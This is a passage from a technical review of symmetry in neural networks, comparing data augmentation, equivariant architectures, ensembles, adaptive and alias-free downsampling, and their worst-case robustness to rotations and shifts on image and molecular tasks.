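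For 3D rotations, Shen and colleagues conclude that an unconstrained network may reach a lower loss than an equivariant one for the same computing time. Equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower, partly because their code is less optimised, and that is a large slowdown for removing 2% of the loss. The conclusion is reasonable for average loss on familiar kinds of molecule, which is all the measure covers.

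### Why the percentage doesn't limit the largest error

Let L be the average squared error and s the share of it that comes from imperfect symmetry. The squared deviation ‖z_g − μ‖² then averages sL over all molecules and rotations. Call √L the typical error. By Markov's inequality, the fraction of molecule–rotation pairs that deviate by more than t times the typical error is at most

s / t².

If s is 2%, at most one pair in 5,000 can deviate by more than ten times the typical error. So s limits how often large deviations happen, but not how large they can be. If the whole 2% came from one pair in 10,000, that pair's deviation would be √(0.02/0.0001), or about 14, times the typical error. If it came from one pair in a million, the deviation would be about 141 times the typical error.

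Sampling ten rotations per molecule would probably miss such a spike. A network's output can't change infinitely fast as the molecule turns, and a proven limit on that rate would also limit the spike's size. Shen and colleagues' measure doesn't include such a limit, and they report averages without searching for the worst rotation. Engstrom and colleagues' tests found a gap between random and worst poses, which shows that such a search matters in practice.

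### Quarter-turns on ImageNet-100

Image classifiers can remain far from symmetric even after training on every rotation angle. In *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this on VMamba, a network that reads the patches of an image in sequence along four paths. Rotating the image changes the order of the patches on each path, which can change the network's output. In their equivariant version, EQ-VMamba, the four paths are quarter-turns of one another, and the layers share weights across the four orientations.

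They trained both networks on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 130,000 training images, using four ranges of random rotation. Their equivariance error is the squared difference between a network's outputs for an image and for its quarter-turned copies, normalised for the size of the outputs. The accuracies in the table are percentages of 5,000 test images.

| Training rotations | VMamba, equivariance error | VMamba, upright | VMamba, 90° | VMamba, 180° | VMamba, 270° | EQ-VMamba, all four |
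|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 88.0 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Up to ±30° | 0.440 | 87.8 | 77.8 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 88.6 |
| Up to ±120° | 0.158 | 86.5 | 84.2 | 79.1 | 83.3 | 88.4 |
| Up to ±180° | 0.179 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.5 |

Full augmentation removed most of the accuracy gap between orientations. VMamba lost over 13 points on upside-down pictures when trained without rotated images, but only 1.3 points when trained with rotations of up to ±180 degrees. With full augmentation, its accuracy still varied between 85.0% and 86.5% across the four orientations, and its accuracy on upright pictures was 1.5 points lower than without augmentation.

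Its raw outputs remained much less symmetric than you would expect from these accuracies. Accuracy at the four turns had become more even, but the equivariance error was 0.179, slightly higher than with the ±120-degree range. VMamba's error before training was 0.172. The two errors are only loosely comparable, because an untrained network's outputs carry little information about the picture, but full augmentation didn't bring the error near zero. EQ-VMamba's error was 0.0003 both before and after training, which Zhao, Xie and colleagues attribute to rounding.

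These four accuracies don't determine VMamba's worst-case accuracy, the share of pictures it classifies correctly at every quarter-turn. That share can't exceed 85.0%, VMamba's lowest accuracy at a single turn, and could be as low as 42.0% if no picture fails at more than one turn. EQ-VMamba is exactly invariant to quarter-turns, so its worst-case accuracy equals its accuracy at any single turn, 88.5%.

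The equivariant version had about a third as many parameters (10 million versus 30 million) and needed the same number of arithmetic operations, but ran about 1.2 times slower. Augmentation barely reduced its accuracy on upright inputs. Its exact guarantee covers only quarter-turns, so it has to learn invariance at the angles in between.

Some datasets already contain objects in all orientations. Zhao, Xie and colleagues also trained the networks to label the regions of a picture, and scored how well the labelled regions overlapped the correct ones. Rotating the test pictures lowered VMamba's score from 40.2% to 16.0% on ADE20K, which shows everyday scenes. On two sets of aerial images, the score fell only from 42.6% to 41.7% and from 53.2% to 53.1%, probably because aerial photographs have no fixed upright direction, so ordinary training on them resembles augmentation. EQ-VMamba still scored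 higher on both aerial sets, with 45.7% and 59.5%, so VMamba's average score could be nearly invariant without the network having gained all the accuracy that built-in symmetry can provide.

### The same label for different reasons

In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) studied how networks trained with augmentation produce invariant outputs. They trained small classifiers on MNIST digits in all four quarter-turns, without the 9s, which could be confused with turned 6s. In a second experiment, they used three horizontal wrap-around shifts.

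They compared three ways of making a network invariant, using augmented data for all three. The first network shares weights across the group in its first layer and then pools over the group, which makes it exactly invariant. The second relies on augmentation alone. The third adds a regulariser, a loss term that penalises any difference between the outputs for x and gx.

Besides accuracy, their measures include logit error and saliency similarity. The logit error is half the squared distance between the network's raw class scores (its logits) for x and for gx. The saliency similarity compares which pixels mattered most for the prediction in each orientation. It is the cosine similarity between maps of these pixels after the maps are turned back to a common pose. The results are averages over four training runs.

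| Symmetry | Method | Accuracy (%) | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-turns | Weight sharing | 94.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Quarter-turns | Augmentation | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Quarter-turns | Augmentation and regulariser | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Shifts | Weight sharing | 96.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shifts | Augmentation | 96.2 | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shifts | Augmentation and regulariser | 93.1 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

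The augmented network was nearly as accurate as the one with weight sharing, but its logits changed a great deal when the digit turned, and it relied on different pixels. When Moskalev and colleagues plotted the features in its next-to-last layer, different orientations of one digit often landed far apart, although within the region for the correct class. They conclude that the network learned separate features for each orientation instead of one set that works for all.

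Both measures may exaggerate the difference. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the logit error but not the predicted probabilities, and the error also grows with the size of the logits. The saliency maps keep only pixels with at least 90% of the maximum importance, so a modest change in which pixel ranks highest can lower the similarity considerably. Still, the networks with weight sharing score perfectly on both measures, and the augmented networks score far worse.

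These differences matter when the inputs change. Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits into Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and rotated the blended images. The augmented network's predicted probabilities depended on orientation after even a slight blend, while the networks with weight sharing or the regulariser stayed close to invariant even under heavy blending. A network that has learned to recognise a 4 separately in each orientation will not necessarily respond the same way to a sleeve shown in four orientations.

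### What the regulariser costs

The regulariser made invariance more reliable, but it lowered accuracy by 6.1 points for quarter-turns and 3.1 points for shifts. Moskalev and colleagues trace the loss to a side effect, which they derive for a network with a single linear layer, h(x) = Wx. Let ε = x − gx be the change that the transformation makes to the input. The penalty is ½‖Wε‖², and its gradient is Wεεᵀ. If training follows this gradient in very small steps, the weights after time t are

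W(t) = W(0) exp(−εεᵀt).

The penalty shrinks W's response to every ε that occurs in training towards zero and leaves the rest of W unchanged. It therefore never increases the layer's greatest sensitivity to its input, as measured by the largest singular value of W.

The proof covers the penalty alone, without the classification loss that pushes the weights the other way. But Moskalev and colleagues found the same tendency in the trained multilayer networks. All three forms of the penalty they tried made the network much less sensitive to input changes of any kind and lowered its accuracy. The regularised network seems to have become invariant partly by responding less to everything, including the details that distinguish one digit from another.

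It is uncertain how well these results apply to other networks. Moskalev and colleagues used five-layer perceptrons with 230,000 parameters and no convolutions, trained on 10,000 images. They also set the penalty high enough to reach a saliency similarity of 0.95, and a weaker penalty might reduce accuracy less. Yang and colleagues, who regularised image classifiers against small rotations and shifts, claim in their title that such a penalty boosts accuracy. The decay in invariance on unfamiliar inputs seems more general, since *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* reported the same pattern in much larger vision models.

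### Averaging over many training runs

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that have the same architecture but were trained from different random starting weights. Two papers prove that with full augmentation, the average over all possible starting weights is exactly equivariant, even though the individual networks are not. This also holds for unfamiliar inputs.

*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves this for infinitely wide networks, using the same kernel theory as Perin and Deny. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) then shows, with a simpler argument, that the result holds at any width.

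Write f_w for the network with weights w. For a suitable architecture, there is a way to turn the weights themselves, written g·w, such that

f_{g·w}(gx) = ρ(g) f_w(x).

In a perceptron that reads an image, for instance, g·w moves each first-layer weight to the pixel where the rotation would put it. The network with turned weights then treats the turned image exactly as the original network treats the original image. The proof follows the two networks through training:

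1. The starting weights come from a symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, so w and g·w are equally likely.
2. The augmented loss is the same for w and g·w, because it already averages over every turn. A training step from g·w is therefore the turned version of the step from w, and the two networks remain turned copies of each other.
3. After any amount of training, each network still has an equally likely turned partner. Writing E for the average over all runs gives E[f_w(gx)] = E[f_{g·w}(gx)] = ρ(g) E[f_w(x)].

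The last expression is the definition of equivariance for the average. The argument holds even if x is unlike the training data or training failed. If the program draws its transformations at random, two runs won't match step for step, but the argument still holds for the distribution over runs.

The two theorems rest on different assumptions:

| | Gerken and Kessel | Nordenfors and Flinth |
|---|---|---|
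| Network width | Infinite | Any |
| Group | Finite | Any compact group, such as all 3D rotations |
| Augmentation | Every transformed copy of every example | Every copy, or random draws from the whole group |
| Loss | Squared error | Any loss that respects the symmetry |
| Other conditions | Standard layer types, such as fully connected and convolutional | Symmetric starting weights, equivariant nonlinearities, and an architecture that allows the turned weights |

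Many ordinary architectures meet the last condition. For example, a square convolutional filter is still square after a quarter-turn. But rotating a filter restricted to a lopsided set of pixels would produce one that the architecture doesn't allow, so the proof would fail. Both theorems also require complete coverage, so they don't contradict Perin and Deny's finding that networks often fail on a pose withheld from training. If training uses only a finite subgroup, such as the 60 rotational symmetries of an icosahedron, the theorem guarantees equivariance only for those rotations. For an invariant task, Gerken and Kessel prove that the average's error at any other rotation is at most proportional to its distance from the nearest rotation included.

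### How many networks are enough?

Nobody can average over all starting weights, and a finite ensemble is only approximately equivariant. For very wide networks, Gerken and Kessel show that an ensemble's output at x lies within δ of the ideal average, with probability at least 1 − p, if the number of members M satisfies

M > −(2Σ(x)/δ²) ln(√π p),

where Σ(x) is the variance of the members' outputs at x. Suppose the aim is to get within a tenth of the members' standard deviation with 95% probability. The formula then requires 485 networks. Getting within a hundredth requires about 48,500, because the error shrinks only with the square root of M. The bound applies to one input at a time, and an input on which the members disagree more needs a larger ensemble for the same precision. Nordenfors and Flinth make no claim about finite ensembles and leave their error to later work.

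In experiments, the ensembles were much more symmetric than their members. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, which doesn't change when the grid makes a quarter-turn, and tested them on random grids with values far larger than any in training. For large ensembles of wide networks, the averaged prediction varied over the four rotations by about 0.8% of a typical energy, compared with 82% for individual networks. A single augmented network is equivalent to one member of an ensemble, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its symmetry.

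In the image results, the remaining error disappears slowly. Both papers count the images in an orbit that receive the same label as the unrotated image, including that image itself, so a perfect score for quarter-turns is 4. Gerken and Kessel trained on images of clothing and tested on images of digits. A single augmented network scored 3.41, an ensemble of 100 scored 3.85, and an equivariant network scored 4. With sixteen rotations, the ensemble scored 15.24 out of 16, about the same as the equivariant network's 15.08, because that network is no longer exactly equivariant when rotations finer than a quarter-turn require interpolation.

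Nordenfors and Flinth trained an ensemble of 1,000 small convolutional networks on digits. It scored 3.97 on new digits and 3.89 on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, so its labels weren't fully invariant. They attribute this to the ensemble's finite size. In support, they found that before training, the ensemble's predicted probabilities varied less between orientations as they added members.

Nordenfors and Flinth also trained an ensemble with lopsided filters, for which the theorem doesn't hold. It scored 3.91 on digits and 3.66 on photographs, a smaller loss than one might expect. They suspect the filters were close enough to symmetric for the proof to hold approximately, but say their theory can't completely explain the result.

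An ensemble of 1,000 networks also takes 1,000 training runs, and each prediction takes 1,000 evaluations. Averaging one network's outputs over the four quarter-turns takes only four evaluations and gives exact symmetry for those turns.

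## Do equivariant networks keep their guarantee on pixel images?

An equivariant network's guarantee covers only the transformations in its built-in group, and it holds only if every layer is equivariant to them. Both conditions can fail on pixel images. Most rotations don't move pixels exactly onto other pixels, so the only rotations in the built-in group are usually quarter-turns. A layer that shrinks the image can break equivariance even for a one-pixel shift.

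### Quarter-turns don't cover a 30-degree attack

Yang and colleagues attacked an equivariant network with the grid of 775 rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used. The network followed Cohen and Welling's design and was equivariant to quarter-turns, mirror reflections and whole-pixel shifts. They compared it with ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Standard training included small random shifts but no rotations. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over five training runs.

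| Network and training | CIFAR-10, upright | CIFAR-10, worst on grid | SVHN, upright | SVHN, worst on grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Equivariant, standard | 93.4 | 16.9 | 96.1 | 25.1 |
| Ordinary, random rotations | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Equivariant, random rotations | 93.1 | 71.6 | 95.1 | 84.9 |
| Ordinary, random rotations and penalty | 89.3 | 73.5 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
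| Ordinary, worst-of-10 | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Ordinary, worst-of-10 and penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |

Without rotated training images, the equivariant network was only seven points better than the ordinary one under the CIFAR-10 attack. With them, it was 13 points better. Built-in symmetry therefore helped, but augmentation made a much larger difference. (The equivariant network also had 44 layers and the ordinary one 32, so the architectures differ in more than their symmetry.)

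The likely explanation is that the attack used almost no transformations from the built-in group. Of the grid's 31 angles, only 0 degrees is a multiple of 90, so 750 of the 775 transformations include a rotation that the guarantee doesn't cover. Because of the shared weights, a network that misclassifies a cup at 20 degrees also misclassifies it at 110, 200 and 290 degrees, but the architecture doesn't link its prediction at 20 degrees to its prediction at 0.

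A 20-degree rotation of a pixel image can't be undone exactly, so it doesn't behave like a member of a group. Rotating the image interpolates between pixels and cuts off the corners, so turning it back by 20 degrees gives a blurred copy with black edges. A quarter-turn of a square image, however, only rearranges the pixels, so three more quarter-turns restore the original.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how far an attacker had rotated and shifted a CIFAR-10 picture. When the program used the estimate to reverse the rotation and shift in the attacked picture, the classifier's worst-case accuracy was 43% to 45%. When it subtracted the estimate from the attacker's transformation and applied the remainder to the original picture, worst-case accuracy was 83% to 84%. A deployed system couldn't use the second method because it doesn't have the original.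 The 40-point difference comes from transforming the picture twice, which adds blur and large black areas.

### Penalising changes in the prediction

The penalty in the table is a simple addition to augmentation. For each training picture x, the program makes a random copy x′, rotated and shifted within the attack's limits, and minimises

L(f(x), y) + λ D(f(x′), f(x)),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and λ sets the weight of the penalty. On CIFAR-10 this raised an ordinary network's worst-case accuracy by 15 points over plain augmentation, to slightly above the equivariant network's. It also did a little better than worst-of-10 training without a penalty, and it took less computation.

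The best result on CIFAR-10, 78.9%, came from combining a penalty with gradient search for harmful poses. Gradient search was a weak attack, but it can evidently still find useful training examples. With one form of the penalty, choosing training poses by five gradient steps per picture gave 77.8% worst-case accuracy, while choosing the worst of ten random poses gave 75.9%.

Moskalev and colleagues found that a similar penalty lowered accuracy by three to six points. Here, compared with plain augmentation, the penalty lowered accuracy by about half a point on upright CIFAR-10 pictures and raised it by two points on SVHN. The results are compatible because the penalties differ in strength and the networks differ in design. Yang and colleagues also found that upright accuracy fell as λ increased.

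They chose λ by accuracy on the test grid, which favours the regularised networks, although a wide range of λ values beat unregularised training. They didn't apply the penalty to the equivariant network, so the comparison doesn't show that regularisation makes built-in symmetry redundant. Even the best regularised network lost 11 points between upright pictures and the worst pose.

### Tests that match the group

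A more recent experiment supports the explanation that Yang and colleagues' attack fell outside the group. In *GC-LIF*, Luu, Luu and Thang (2026) tested four small networks on every quarter-turn of each picture, then on every multiple of 45 degrees. Two were ordinary convolutional networks, one with built-in rotations and one without. The other two were spiking networks, whose neurons accumulate input over several time steps and emit a 1 whenever the total passes a threshold.

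The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over all the turns in each test and over four training runs. For the eight-turn test, Luu and colleagues built separate equivariant networks with eight orientations instead of four.

| Network | Upright (%) | Four turns, no augmentation (%) | Four turns, augmentation (%) | Eight turns, no augmentation (%) | Eight turns, augmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
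| Ordinary | 79.9 | 46.7 | 73.0 | 39.0 | 67.5 |
| Equivariant | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 64.9 | 78.4 |
| Spiking | 75.8 | 46.7 | 67.0 | 37.9 | 60.0 |
| Equivariant spiking | 73.6 | 73.6 | 73.3 | 59.8 | 72.4 |

The equivariant networks were as accurate on images rotated by quarter-turns as on upright ones, even though they were trained only on upright images. Augmentation did not improve this accuracy. The equivariant spiking network gave each test image the same label in all four orientations. Luu and colleagues found the same when they added reflections to both the symmetry group and the test.

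The guarantee failed at 45 degrees, even though the networks had a filter for each of the eight orientations. Turning a filter, which is a small grid of numbers, by 45 degrees requires sampling it at new points, as does turning the picture. The equivariant spiking network's predictions agreed on only 71% of the turned CIFAR-10 pictures. At this angle, augmentation raised the equivariant networks' accuracy by about 13 points. Yang and colleagues also found that built-in symmetry was sufficient inside the group but that training data was needed outside it.

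For quarter-turns, the equivariant network without augmentation had a higher average score than the ordinary network with augmentation on all five datasets, and the difference was clear on three. The constraint lowered scores on upright pictures by at most 2.3 points. The equivariant network needed about four times as many multiplications as the ordinary one for a similar number of weights. All the networks and pictures were small, and four training runs leave wide margins of error.

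Luu and colleagues also show how easily an implementation can lose exactness:

- A spiking neuron has a threshold and a leak, which is the rate at which its stored total decays. If these differ between positions that a turn exchanges, the network loses its equivariance. In an untrained three-layer network, a variation of 1% across orientations made 7% of the spikes disagree.
- A sign error in how the filter turns leaves half-turns exact and breaks quarter-turns. A developer who tests only half-turns won't notice it.
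- Turning the input changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so the rounding. After training, fewer than one spike in 10,000 differed for this reason, and no prediction changed.

Luu and colleagues also had to choose how the network shrinks its feature maps. Suppose a row has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and a layer keeps every second one: 0, 2, 4 and 6. A half-turn reverses the row, so the layer now keeps the values that were at 7, 5, 3 and 1, which it discarded before. Averaging neighbouring pairs avoids the problem because the same values stay paired when the row is reversed, so their networks average instead of skipping positions. Skipping also breaks invariance to shifts, and averaging isn't enough to fix that.

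### What happens when a layer keeps every second position

Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps to save computation and to let later layers respond to larger parts of the image. They usually do this by keeping every second position, which is called a stride of 2. If x(n) is the value at position n of a one-dimensional signal, the layer outputs x(0), x(2), x(4) and so on.

Shifting the input by two positions moves the output by one, as it should. Shifting it by one position gives a different set of numbers, because the layer now keeps the values that were at odd positions. For example, a single spike at position 2 appears in the output, but it vanishes if it moves to position 3.

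Averaging over all positions at the end of the network doesn't restore invariance. Before the shift, the final sum includes the even values, and after it, the odd values. The difference is

Σ x(2n) − Σ x(2n + 1) = Σ (−1)ⁿ x(n),

which measures how strongly the signal contains the fastest oscillation the grid can hold, up at one position and down at the next. This is aliasing. Sampling at every second position can't represent oscillations that fast, so they appear as a false change in the slower ones.

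In a network with several strided layers, the strides multiply. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give a combined factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2. Exact invariance is then expected only when the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of 60 pixels, which is the case for one shift in 3,600.

One study shifted 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel, without searching for a direction that would change the label. Moving the crop window over a larger photograph changed the top label from two published versions of ResNet-50 on 6% and 14% of pictures. Shrinking each picture and shifting it on a black background raised those figures to 20% and 29%. Classifiers that read the features of early layers changed their label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth, as expected if each stride makes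 the features less stable under shifts.

Training on random crops taught these networks some invariance, but mainly for pictures like those in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label when a picture's features closely matched its nearest training examples, but it changed the label nearly 30% of the time for the least typical pictures, even when Azulay and Weiss used the same kind of cropping as in training. They suggest that photographers' habits explain this. Almost every picture of a Tibetan terrier in ImageNet is a close-up with the face in the centre, so a network can fit the training data without learning to recognise a small dog near the edge.

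### Why blurring is only a partial remedy

Engineers normally prevent aliasing by blurring a signal before they sample it. The table shows this process for a spike and for the same spike shifted by one position, in an example adapted from Azulay and Weiss. The blur spreads each value over five positions with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. The last row shows the values after subtracting 5 and applying a ReLU, as a layer with a bias of −5 would.

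| Step | Spike at position 3 | Spike at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original signal | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Sampled without blurring | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Blurred | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Blurred, then sampled | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 |
| After subtracting 5 and ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

After blurring and sampling, both versions sum to 8, because the blur removes the fastest oscillation completely (1 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 1 = 0). In a purely linear network, the final average would be the same for both. But the individual numbers still differ, and the ReLU can turn that difference into a different sum, depending on the learned weights and biases, so blurring can't guarantee invariance.

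Trained networks have the same limit. Even with blurring added, a one-pixel shift changed the label they gave to about 15% of the shrunken pictures.

Azulay and Weiss got exact invariance by removing all strides. For any picture, such a network gives the same output after any whole-pixel shift that keeps the picture in the frame. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was around 80%, about the same as that of a similar network with strides. But without strides, every layer works at full resolution, which takes too much computation for large pictures.

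### Letting the picture choose the sampling grid

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, found a way to keep the strides. A shift by one position swaps the values at even and odd positions but doesn't change the values themselves. Their layer therefore keeps whichever set has the larger sum of squares, instead of always keeping the even one.

In the signal 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, the even positions hold 0, 3, 0 and the odd positions hold 0, 1, 0, so the layer keeps 0, 3, 0. After a shift by one, the signal is 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0. The even positions now hold 0, 0, 1 and the odd positions hold 0, 3, 0, so the layer again keeps 0, 3, 0. Because the layer's output is identical up to a shift, a later ReLU can't introduce a difference. A picture has four possible grids instead of two.

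This makes a classifier exactly invariant to every whole-pixel shift that wraps pixels from one side of the picture to the other, provided the convolutions also wrap around and the network ends by averaging over positions. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 gave the same label to shifted pictures 100% of the time, up from 90.9%, and its accuracy on upright pictures rose from 92.0% to 94.0%. On ImageNet, label agreement rose from 80.4% to 100%. The choice is ambiguous when two sets of values tie for the largest size, but this affected at most ten of 50,000 ImageNet pictures.

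The guarantee also held on unfamiliar pictures. Chaman and Dokmanić flipped the CIFAR-10 test set upside down and measured how often a shift left the label unchanged:

| ResNet-18 version | Label unchanged, normal pictures (%) | Label unchanged, flipped pictures (%) | Accuracy, flipped pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift augmentation | 97.8 | 84.9 | 45.0 |
| Blurring | 98.2 | 89.2 | 46.2 |
| Adaptive sampling | 100 | 100 | 44.8 |

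The network trained with augmentation lost much of its learned invariance, while the one with adaptive sampling lost none. But all three networks misclassified more than half of the flipped pictures, so the exactly invariant network was consistently wrong on many of them.

The guarantee does not hold with realistic image borders. With ordinary zero padding and shifts that push part of the picture out of the frame, the label stayed the same 92.5% to 95.2% of the time. This was still two to five percentage points higher than for networks with ordinary strides.

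*Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) extends this idea, noting that the distance the output moves depends on which grid the layer picked. Averaging at the end of the network hides this, but it matters when the output is an image. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) learns from data which grid to pick, instead of always picking the one with the largest values. It also adds a matching upsampling layer that makes networks that output images exactly equivariant.

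### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

A small camera movement rarely shifts the image by a whole number of pixels. A half-pixel shift gives every pixel a new value, so choosing among the existing grids can't recover the old values. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) therefore removes aliasing from every layer.

One approach treats the pixels as samples of a continuous picture that contains no detail too fine for the grid. Only one such picture fits a given set of samples, so a shift by any distance is well defined. The program shifts the continuous picture and samples it again. A layer keeps the guarantee if applying it to the samples gives the same result as applying it to the continuous picture and then sampling.

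The hard part is the nonlinearity. ReLU has a sharp corner, which creates arbitrarily fast oscillations, so no finite grid is fine enough to avoid aliasing. A polynomial creates only a limited range of new frequencies. For a single wave,

cos²(ωt) = ½ + ½ cos(2ωt),

so squaring at most doubles the frequency, and the same limit holds for a sum of waves. Michaeli and colleagues replaced the usual nonlinearity with a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², whose coefficients the network learns, and applied it in four steps:

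1. Resample the feature map on a grid twice as fine.
2. Apply the polynomial at every point.
3. Remove all frequencies that the original grid can't represent.
4. Return to the original grid.

They also had to change the normalisation layers, because dividing each pixel by its own scale is another nonlinearity that causes aliasing.

The table compares three versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on ImageNet. The worst-case columns cover only wrap-around shifts, either 961 in whole-pixel steps or 3,969 in half-pixel steps.

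| Version | Exact for | Unshifted (%) | Worst whole-pixel shift (%) | Worst half-pixel step (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Multiples of the total stride | 82.1 | 76.6 | 73.7 | 84 |
| Adaptive sampling | Whole-pixel shifts | 82.1 | 82.1 | 79.7 | 93 |
| Alias-free | All shifts, including fractions of a pixel | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 418 |

On a third set, of fractional shifts of at most one pixel, adaptive sampling scored 76.3%, slightly below the ordinary network's 77.8%. The exact guarantee for whole-pixel shifts therefore gave no protection against fractional ones, which an attacker with a camera could easily produce.

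Making the network alias-free lowers its accuracy by about one point. Training takes five times as long, and each prediction takes more than six times as long. Michaeli and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to the new normalisation, not to invariance itself, and expect more efficient code to reduce the time.

The alias-free network's guarantee requires wrap-around shifts and ideal interpolation. Wrap-around shifts are realistic for a 360-degree camera that turns horizontally, or for an object on a uniform background, such as a retina in a medical scan. They are unrealistic for most photographs, where a shift brings new content into the frame. Michaeli and colleagues defend the assumption of ideal interpolation by pointing out that a camera lens already blurs away detail too fine for the sensor. When they moved the crop window by up to 10 pixels, the alias-free network was no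 longer invariant, but it was still 2.9 points more accurate than the ordinary one at the worst shift. With black borders and the simpler interpolation that Engstrom and colleagues used, it led both comparison networks by more than four points.

They also repeated the fractional-shift attack on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The attack reduced the other two networks' accuracy by a growing share as the corruption got worse, up to 23%, and had no effect on the alias-free network.

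### Tracing the error to a layer

A test of the whole network shows that the symmetry has failed but not which layer is responsible. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* uses a measure that does both. Let g_t be a rotation by a small angle t, or a shift by a small distance t. The Lie derivative of a network f at input x is

(𝓛f)(x) = d/dt [ρ(g_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0.

This is the rate at which the prediction changes when the program transforms the input slightly and then undoes the transformation on the output. The rate is zero for an equivariant network. The paper averages the size of this rate over the data and calls the result the local equivariance error.

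For two layers, first a and then b, the chain rule gives

𝓛(b ∘ a)(x) = (𝓛b)(a(x)) + Db · (𝓛a)(x),

where Db is the derivative of b at a(x). The first term is the error that the second layer adds, and the second is the first layer's error after b has amplified or reduced it. Applying this repeatedly splits a deep network's error into one contribution per layer, so a researcher can see how much comes from a stride, a nonlinearity or a border.

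The ReLU example suggests one reason scale and training improved equivariance in the paper's vision models more than a special filter did. The error that remains after a blur still depends on the weights, so training can reduce or increase it.

The measure is only a proxy for full equivariance, because it describes very small transformations. For an invariant task, the change over a larger turn T satisfies

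‖f(g_T x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ∫₀ᵀ ‖(𝓛f)(g_t x)‖ dt.

A small derivative along the whole path would therefore guarantee a small change. An average over upright pictures covers only the start of the path, so it can't rule out a large error at 20 degrees.

### Does invariance make pixel attacks easier?

In 2021, Kamath et al. and Singla et al. argued that making a network more robust to rotations and shifts can make it less robust to small changes in pixel values. Michaeli et al. cite Singla et al. for the narrower finding that focusing on wrap-around shifts may make networks more vulnerable to attack.

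Singla and colleagues study a case that shows how this could happen, in which a classifier must tell a white dot from a black dot on a grey background. Suppose the picture has N pixels, and grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1. A linear classifier that is invariant to wrap-around shifts must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the sum of the pixels. The sum is 1 for a white dot, so an attacker who darkens every pixel by slightly more than 1/N makes it negative and flips the label. The length of this change (the square root of the sum of its squares) is about 1/√N, or 0.03 for a 32 × 32 picture. If the dot always appears in the same place, a classifier without this invariance can use that pixel alone, and the attacker then needs a change of length 1.

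Most of this weakness comes from the classifier being linear. A nonlinear invariant rule can add the brightest and darkest pixel values, which gives a positive result for a white dot and a negative one for a black dot. To flip the result for a white dot, the attacker has to lower the white pixel and one other pixel by a half each, a change of length 0.71. No invariant classifier can protect both classes better, because a white dot in one place and a black dot in another are only √2 apart, and the boundary must pass within half that distance of one of them. In this example, invariance itself reduces the safe distance by 29% at any picture size, and the restriction to linear rules causes the rest of the loss.

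A trade-off is therefore possible in principle, but its size in trained networks depends on what they learn. Engstrom and colleagues tested the reverse direction and found that training against pixel changes made networks less robust to rotations and shifts on MNIST but slightly more robust on CIFAR-10. Chaman and Dokmanić, and separately Michaeli and colleagues, tested their exact networks against shifts and ordinary image damage but not against pixel attacks, and the alias-free network's guarantee covers only shifts.

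## Does symmetry carry a model from small systems to larger ones?

Rotations and shifts don't change the number of particles in a system, so equivariance to them only relates inputs of the same size, not a box of 64 atoms to a box of 512. But scientists often need size extrapolation, which means training a model on systems small enough for accurate quantum calculations and then applying it to much larger ones.

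Suppose a model predicts the energy of any system of up to 64 atoms perfectly and outputs zero for anything larger. It is exactly invariant to rotations, translations and reordering of the atoms, because none of these changes the number of atoms, but it is useless for a system of 512 atoms.

### Symmetry, locality and summation

Discussions of equivariant networks often treat several properties as one, because many networks for molecules have all of them. They do different work:

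| Property | What it relates | What it does for larger systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation equivariance | Poses of one system | Nothing by itself |
| Translation equivariance | Positions of one system | Makes the choice of origin irrelevant |
| Permutation symmetry | Orderings of the same particles | Usually comes from shared weights, which let a network accept any number of particles |
| Locality | A particle and its near neighbours | Lets the network treat a large system as many small neighbourhoods |
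| Summation | The parts and the whole | Makes the total grow with the number of parts |

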